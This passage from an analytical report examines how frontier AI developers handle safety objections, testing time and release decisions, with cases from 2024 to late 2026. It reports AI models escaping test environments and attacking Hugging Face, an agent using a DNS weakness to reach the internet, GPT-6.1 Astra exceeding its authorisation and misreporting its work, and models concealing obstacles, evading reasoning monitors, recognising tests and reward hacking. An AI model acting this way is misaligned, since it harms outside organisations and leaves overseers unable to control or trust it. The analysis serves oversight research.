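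The review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies used controlled experiments. About four in five included participants from the United States, and nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they knew the field, but their employer had a stake in it. A large number of interview studies can establish that staff in many companies feel the same pressure, but finding out how often that pressure changes a release decision would require following a series of launches from the first objection to the outcome.

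*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, the companies that build the largest models. Frimpong used "ethics suppression" to mean that formal ethical oversight has little effect on a company's decisions, and distinguished it from "ethics washing", where a company adopts ethical language mainly for its reputation. Under ethics suppression, the reviewers may be sincere and the procedures real, but the reviewers can only advise, have too little time, or share responsibility with so many departments that nobody has to act on what they find.

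The distinction helps people studying management control focus on what a review can change, but it is less useful as evidence. Frimpong worked from company documents, public statements and published reports of controversies, and did not interview anyone. Such controversies were already public at all four companies. The study therefore names patterns in the published accounts but cannot independently confirm them.

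### The tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, a date set by the company's leaders. Two months later the Washington Post reported, mostly from unnamed sources, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers had to finish in one week.

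OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that a week had been enough for them. The team member also said that the timing had been squeezed and that the company was rethinking its approach. In August 2024 OpenAI published the model's system card, which rated its overall risk as medium. The company's safety framework allowed it to release a model with that rating.

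The sources objected to the procedure. They did not claim that the tests had missed a dangerous ability in GPT-4o, and staff had expected it to pass. OpenAI's framework, adopted only five months earlier, was supposed to make a release depend on the test results. If the leaders had already fixed the date and planned the party, staff had reason to doubt that a bad result would have stopped the launch, and a good result could not settle that doubt. It was also a tense time at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling future models, resigned in the same week as the launch.

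### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that testing had lasted six months and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step, had less than a week. The sources attributed the shorter testing periods to competition.

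OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is partly reasonable, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and testers can apply what they learned from one model to the next. The six months spent testing GPT-4 may also have been unusually long.

Automating tests saves the most time on questions someone has already thought of. If the account of GPT-4 is right, testers found some of its abilities only after working with it for weeks, and running old questions faster would not necessarily replace that work. Although the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test was, a six-day test would miss abilities that take two months to find.

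A month later, *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles, described similar pressure elsewhere. The reporters had spoken to more than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley. Some, who were former employees, said companies were putting new products ahead of research and safety checks, and that staff faced tighter timelines. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had written a memo in February urging AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and to stop building "nanny products". At Meta, current and former employees said a product group had sidelined the company's long-standing research laboratory.

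James White of CalypsoAI, a company that audits AI models for security, told the reporters that newer models were easier to trick into harmful answers. His firm sells protection against that danger, which gave him an interest in making the claim, but he had also tested the models. OpenAI itself conceded that it was wrong to release a model in April 2025 even though expert testers had said its behaviour felt off.

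### Google's late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later, on 16 April. In 2023 and 2024, Google and other developers had promised governments that they would report publicly on the abilities and risks of their major models. Critics said Google had broken that promise, and 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter in August 2025.

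Google said that it had tested the model for safety before anyone outside the company could use it. It called the March version "experimental" and planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Nobody inside Google is publicly known to have objected to the launch, so the case is weak evidence that managers overruled a safety concern. It is better evidence that launch pressure can affect reporting, since Google released the model before it published the safety report.

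The dispute also depended on a label, as NASA's handling of foam strikes had. Google's description of the model as "experimental" determined when its reporting duty began, even though the public could use the model. A company that commits to report at release can use a label in this way unless the commitment defines release as the moment when outsiders gain access.

### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

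In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing them. The reporters had seen the emails.

According to the report as reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, the executives told the two employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. They also said staff had raised such concerns for months, including questions about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

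In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their contained environment during a test of their abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not instructed them to do so.

The warnings and the incident both concerned how closely OpenAI supervised models under test. The reporters did not show that the gap described in the emails allowed the attack, or that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped it. In a later review, OpenAI found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. These cases support the employees' general complaint about monitoring, but they do not show what caused the July attack.

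It is also unclear who made the decision. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Frenkel and colleagues did not name the executives who answered the emails. If Altman never saw the warnings, a better reporting line might have helped. But the employees had already written to top executives, who knew of the concern when they chose the schedule.

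Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged a need to move faster and said the company had slowed some development. He did not dispute the contents of the emails in the published account.

Some outside researchers gave a different account of their treatment. Staff of the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private conversations. The report made no progress in the official reporting programme until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey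 and friends at the company, who responded well. Like the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, these researchers got further through personal contacts than through formal channels.

A review just before release would have come too late to address the two employees' concern, because testing the models was already putting other organisations at risk. A planned release date had shortened the time for precautions long before the release decision. Companies that require safety approval only at the end of the process would miss this kind of danger.

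### David Robinson's essay

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary.

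Robinson's argument was more about culture than any one release. As quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he traced OpenAI's approach to safety to an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He thought people who had succeeded through extreme confidence would struggle to show the humility their work now required. People Matters reported that he told readers to look beyond specific rules and new laws, and that he no longer considered iterative deployment enough for increasingly powerful systems.

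This criticism is serious because Robinson had helped write the rules. If Robinson is right, a developer can follow its own framework at every launch and still be careless, because rushed staff will settle doubtful questions in favour of going ahead. In Simons's terms, the developer would have a boundary system without the belief system needed to apply it well.

Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow from industries that already manage serious hazards. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his comparison with power plants and busy airports, which use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. The comparison is limited because power plants run for decades on known designs, while a frontier developer changes its product every few months. Robinson could reply that developers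 should therefore change their products less often.

He also proposed developing new science before anyone builds much more capable systems. He was concerned that a model might recognise a behavioural test, do well on it, and then act differently in use. More time, which the testers of GPT-4o and o3 wanted, might not solve this problem. If models can tell when people are testing them, a longer version of the same test might only produce a more convincing wrong answer.

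OpenAI responded that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training. The company had halted some training and withheld a model in the preceding weeks, which gives some support to the first part of its reply. But it made those decisions after serious incidents, and Robinson's complaint was that the company waited for problems before taking more care.

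### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by systems their companies had not yet released. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, who said the newest systems could do much more than people could reliably control. Models sometimes learned to cheat on their training tasks, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

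Business Today reported that some of the staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and felt that their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

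OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe. This is sound, since the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test. Anthropic also said it might hold back a release even at a cost to itself, and told Axios that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the Axios report contained no answer from executives to the specific charge about profit.

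The Axios account shows what some employees expected their leaders to do. It does not describe a launch that went ahead over objections, because the companies had not released the models in question. Two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of staff, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be among the most worried. Even so, the report is evidence of concern beyond OpenAI, at a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

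### How reliable are these accounts?

Most of the sources for these stories are unnamed, which makes it hard to judge what they knew. A tester who had a week with o3 can describe that week but may not know what other testers were doing. Readers also cannot tell whether the same few people spoke to several newspapers, so they cannot add up the sources cited in different stories. The reporters had good reason to protect their sources, since employees who discuss confidential work may lose their jobs.

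The New York Times account of the two warnings is the strongest because its reporters saw messages written before the incident. This rules out that the employees later remembered their doubts as clearer than they had been. The claim that no new security measures followed still depends on the employees' word. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as it disclosed. The lawsuit is a reason to read the article's wording carefully, but not to doubt that the messages exist.

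Former employees can speak more freely, and Robinson had seen more launches from the inside than almost any outsider. But people who resign over safety are those who found the company's approach hardest to accept. Colleagues who thought the precautions adequate mostly stayed and had little reason to write an essay saying so. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because current staff may also fear the consequences of speaking.

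Most of the documented cases involve OpenAI. It may take more risks than its rivals, but it also attracts more press attention than most developers and has lost many safety staff who were willing to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told the New York Times that the security failures were in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Documented cases outside OpenAI include Google's late model card and Microsoft's early test of its Bing chatbot in India without a joint safety board's approval. This is too little evidence to rank the companies, and a firm with no reported cases may be careful or may just keep its problems private.

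A larger gap is that nobody has counted the objections that managers were right to overrule. Objections make news when an accident follows and are usually forgotten otherwise. Suppose a developer makes 50 releases, and its executives overrule safety staff who object to 20 of them. Two of those 20 releases cause serious harm, as does one of the other 30. Journalists who hear only about the two would conclude that the staff saw the danger and the executives ignored them, while the executives could answer that the other 18 objections were false alarms.

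Both would be correct, but neither fact alone would show what the executives should have done. In this invented case, 10% of the releases that drew an objection caused serious harm, compared with about 3% of the others, so an objection did indicate higher risk, even though most of the releases that drew one caused no serious harm. If a delay would always have prevented the harm, delaying all 20 releases would have been worthwhile as long as one serious harm was worse than ten delays. That might not be true for a model that gives poor advice, but it almost certainly would be for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

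Finding the real numbers would require a record of every objection, including those that managers accepted, with the reasons for each decision and what happened afterwards. No frontier developer is known to have published such a record.

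## When have safety concerns delayed or stopped a release?

Developers are more open about releases they held back than about objections they overruled, so the public record covers several of the held-back releases in some detail. Most of the well-documented cases were OpenAI's, and most date from the second half of 2026.

In July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Sam Altman announced a delay. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, OpenAI needed to find any serious fault before release.

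### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because its models had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff examined each workload separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted that run on 28 August while still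 holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first warned publicly about Astra's abilities. It had not announced a launch date, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted, so outsiders cannot tell how late the release was.

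OpenAI presented the slowdown as the company's decision and named no individual who made it. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, explained it in public. Glaese said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", Business Today reported. The slowdown therefore had no set end date, and anyone who wanted to restart a training run had to show that it was secure. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof had instead fallen on those who wanted to delay.

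OpenAI said that meeting the standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It did estimate one continuing expense. For every 100 units of computing that a monitored model uses, the new monitoring takes roughly another 20. The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so other research had to wait longer. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.)

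Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a positive sign. She argued that pacing development means taking however long is needed to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The August slowdown fits her description well. Axios also reported that several leaders of OpenAI's safety and ethics work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. These departures make it hard to attribute the slowdown to the safety team gaining influence.

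### The halt after 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The run should have had no internet access. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

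A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. The software detected this problem quickly, but staff were slow to respond. If the alert was highest-priority, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026). The halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which credits the dates to OpenAI. On 17 November, however, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said training had "only recently resumed". Both accounts could be right if OpenAI restarted its work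 in stages, as it had in August.

OpenAI gave up about eleven days of work on its most capable models, perhaps more, but customers could still use the models already on sale. It also accepted a lasting restriction, concluding in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The incident of 20 September involved a different model.

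Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These were staying within scope and authorisation (doing only what the user has allowed) and accurately reporting its work to the user. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose what it had or had not done. Citing the Journal, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

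An unauthorised action and a false report are worse together, because the false report may keep the user from ever discovering an action they could otherwise often undo.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If a user asks for an updated sales report and the file with the latest figures is locked, a lazy model stops, while a persistent one might find a colleague's saved password, open the file and finish the report without mentioning the password. Training that rewards only finished reports favours the persistent model.

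The trade-off between persistence and staying within authorisation is not absolute, as one of OpenAI's tests for the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows. In the test, an automatic reviewer refuses an action, and the model can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. Looking for a safer alternative is both persistent and authorised. A model therefore has to distinguish an obstacle it may work around from a refusal it must accept, which is harder than being more or less persistent.

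The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the decision, which makes this one of the few known cases in which staff doubts preceded a withheld release. OpenAI did not say who made the final decision. It published no score or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two requirements, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

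OpenAI scrapped an October model launch over safety standards and had to announce the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had introduced products in the past. But it still had new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

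### What OpenAI released next

GPT-6.1 Sol, from a cheaper line for everyday work, followed soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's system cards, also shows GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In early November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security researchers. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company had trained it to attack only authorised targets. Training a model to respect limits may be easier in security research than in office work, because a researcher can list the permitted targets in advance and few office tasks come with such a list.

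OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it was withholding 6.1 Astra. Some news reports had called the earlier decision a delay and others a cancellation, but in practice OpenAI skipped 6.1.

The changes OpenAI described were mostly procedural. It had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on general release. On a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost.

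The safety results also use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The card has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists concealing such obstacles as an alignment failure.

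OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for poor reporting, then less than two months later released 6.2, which reported its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or its reporting may have mattered only in combination with its unauthorised actions. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard. Comparing 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests would help to settle this, but the summary compares 6.2 only with GPT-6 Astra.

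Thezvi thought even equal scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected tests to become more misleading as models improve. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

Independent testing by the startup Gray Swan gave a more favourable result. It measured reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Reward hacking is related to ignoring limits, but a low rate does not show that a model reports its work honestly. Because the rates vary so widely, a model that one company withholds might also behave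 better than one that another company sells.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later restricted the release of Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A developer that restricts a release still learns from the users it admits, but it gives up sales to everyone else.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Exame (2026), the company also suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Like OpenAI in its September halt, Anthropic interrupted internal work but did not withdraw a product. The main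 loss was research time, including time for tests that would have shown how dangerous the models were.

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An example of a company restraining itself supports that position, so he had a reason to mention the delay, but that does not mean the delay didn't happen.

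### Why did these cases end differently?

Staff objected before GPT-4o's launch that the tests were rushed, and the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives in 2026 objected that monitoring was weak. Both complaints were about how the company looked for problems. When OpenAI slowed down or stopped in 2026, it usually had a specific finding, such as an attack on another company, an agent that had reached the internet, or a model that had missed the standard. Similarly, NASA grounded shuttles over visible cracks but not over doubts that engineers could not quantify.

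Five of OpenAI's release decisions show that this explanation has exceptions.

| Model | Reason for concern | Recent public incident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff thought the tests were rushed | None known | Released |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Safety tests and review unfinished | None known | Delayed |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Yes | Delayed, then released |
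| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Yes | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Released |

OpenAI delayed the open-weight model because tests were unfinished, without reporting a specific fault. It released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a measured decline in reporting.

The attack on Hugging Face probably changed how OpenAI treated safety concerns. Employees who asked for better monitoring before the attack said they got no new measures. Within weeks of the attack, the company was paying for extensive monitoring and had stopped work that lacked it. The comparison is fairly strong evidence because it involves the same company and much the same concern. But the evidence about Astra's abilities arrived in the same weeks, and OpenAI gave both the attack and that evidence as reasons. The delay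 in July 2025 also shows that a company can postpone a release without a public incident.

OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in writing beforehand, which helps explain Astra's delay. The Next Web reported that the company had also tightened controls in June 2026, before the attack, when its models neared the top threshold for biology. However, a written standard stops only models that fail it, and GPT-4o passed. OpenAI's measures in August also went beyond its framework, which the company said it would have to extend. A developer can also weaken its standard. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued.

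Having another product to sell made it easier to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI already had GPT-4 to sell when it hurried to release GPT-4o.

The involvement of senior executives is similarly ambiguous. Pachocki and Glaese publicly explained the August slowdown, but OpenAI's leaders also chose GPT-4o's launch date. Execut
attention can speed up a release as easily as delay it. Public statements made after a decision cannot show whether executives' involvement amounted to interactive control.

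Government attention created pressure both for and against delaying releases. OpenAI told the White House about the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed the decision the day before AI executives met President Trump. Politicians from both main parties supported limits on AI development. But Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", CBS News reported. A company trying to please him therefore had little reason to hold back a product.

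The public incident, the executives' involvement and the government's interest all became stronger influences after July 2026, so which mattered most cannot be determined from the cases that summer and autumn. The cases are better evidence that neither a written standard nor a substitute product was enough by itself to produce caution. A more informative case would be a model that narrowly fails a published standard when those three influences are weak, a rival is about to launch, and the developer has nothing else new to sell.

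### Could a delay be publicity, or cover for a weak product?

A sceptic could see these delays as advertising. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful, which may appeal to investors. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to Bloomberg. A developer might also cite safety concerns when it is really withholding a model because it performed worse than hoped.

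Developers sometimes withhold models for commercial reasons. In 2024 Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the promise from its website. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the research firm SemiAnalysis said the model worked well but that Anthropic used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Larger models cost more to run, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for the older Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Sonnet. But Bloomberg had reported that several developers were disappointed with their recent large models. Outsiders could not tell which account was right, and neither involved safety.

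The publicity explanation fits August 2026 better than September. In August OpenAI drew attention to how capable Astra was. In September it admitted that a model had acted without permission and misreported its work, which could discourage businesses from giving such a model access to their files. Even in August, though, the slowdown stopped work that many employees were doing, and they could have contradicted the company if it had invented the pause.

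There is less evidence against the weak-product explanation. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which suggests it had improved in at least one commercially useful way. But that is OpenAI's own claim, and outsiders cannot judge the model's overall quality without published scores. Within two months, the company had a successor that was cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher. If its managers expected this in September, they knew they would lose little by skipping 6.1.

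OpenAI could have had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. A commercial motive would make the decision weaker evidence of what the company will do when a model fails and no replacement is close to ready, though it would not make the safety findings false.

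## Can test results and capability thresholds hold against a deadline?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model missed a standard the company had not published, so outsiders could not compare the result with the standard. Developers write safety frameworks partly to set such standards in advance for the most serious dangers. In Simons's terms, a safety framework is a boundary system that a company enforces through diagnostic controls. How well the boundary holds near a launch date depends on the tests and on how the framework's wording ties a test score to a release decision.

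### From a score to a release condition

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented one.

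OpenAI staff first run automated tests with preset warning scores, which the company calls "indicative thresholds". They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask experts to study it more closely. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how effective they are.

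OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical capability, its policy is to "halt further development".

People must use judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which a score alone does not settle, and what counts as "sufficiently", which no number defines. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that OpenAI had stated no level of assurance for its safeguards. Without one, ailabwatch argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Discretion can favour caution, as it did when OpenAI's staff distrusted Astra's perfect score and built a harder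 test, but a manager with a launch in six days could use the same discretion to keep to the schedule.

Anthropic specifies less in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plan and a separate recommendation for the whole industry. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against this, including classifiers, access controls and security measures. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more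 likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

Even Anthropic's most numerical threshold depends on judgement. It concerns the automation of AI research, and one way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing each year as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently. Their effective resources would grow 9-fold in a year (3 × 3), and two years of that progress in one would make them grow 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and judge whether AI or something else, such as extra staff, had caused the increase.

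Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, it runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model outside Google, to establish that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. "Manageable" is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently".

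### Astra and the missing standard

Astra was the first model to test the top level of OpenAI's capability scale, Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. The framework defined the Critical threshold but did not specify the safeguards for models that reached it, and its worked examples of safeguards were for High models.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cyber attack. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. It is not known to have published a revised framework before the release. OpenAI had set the threshold for danger 16 months in advance, but it worked out what counted as adequate protection while the release was pending.

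As precautions, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write, cut risky work off from the internet, and monitored all of Astra's tool use inside the company. It also built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. In 100 independent tests, a model that attempts a break-in 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making no attempt.

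OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm under its existing framework. Two weeks earlier, it had said it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. The two statements are compatible, since a company can do more than its own rules require, but outsiders had no earlier standard for Critical safeguards to check the conclusion against. It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt, because it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls after a two-week pause. The answer depends on when the new standards count as having been specified.

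OpenAI also revised its rules because it had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that begins at a threshold has this weakness, because underestimating a model also removes the monitoring that might have corrected the estimate. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, even if the model has not failed a test for a particular danger.

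The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was still unfinished in the autumn. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September. They include tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with limits beyond which training may not proceed, and alerts that automatically pause a run. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The guidelines did not cover deployment inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI published an account of its practices from training to release, but it is not known to have replaced the Preparedness Framework by the end of that month.

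### When a rival is less careful

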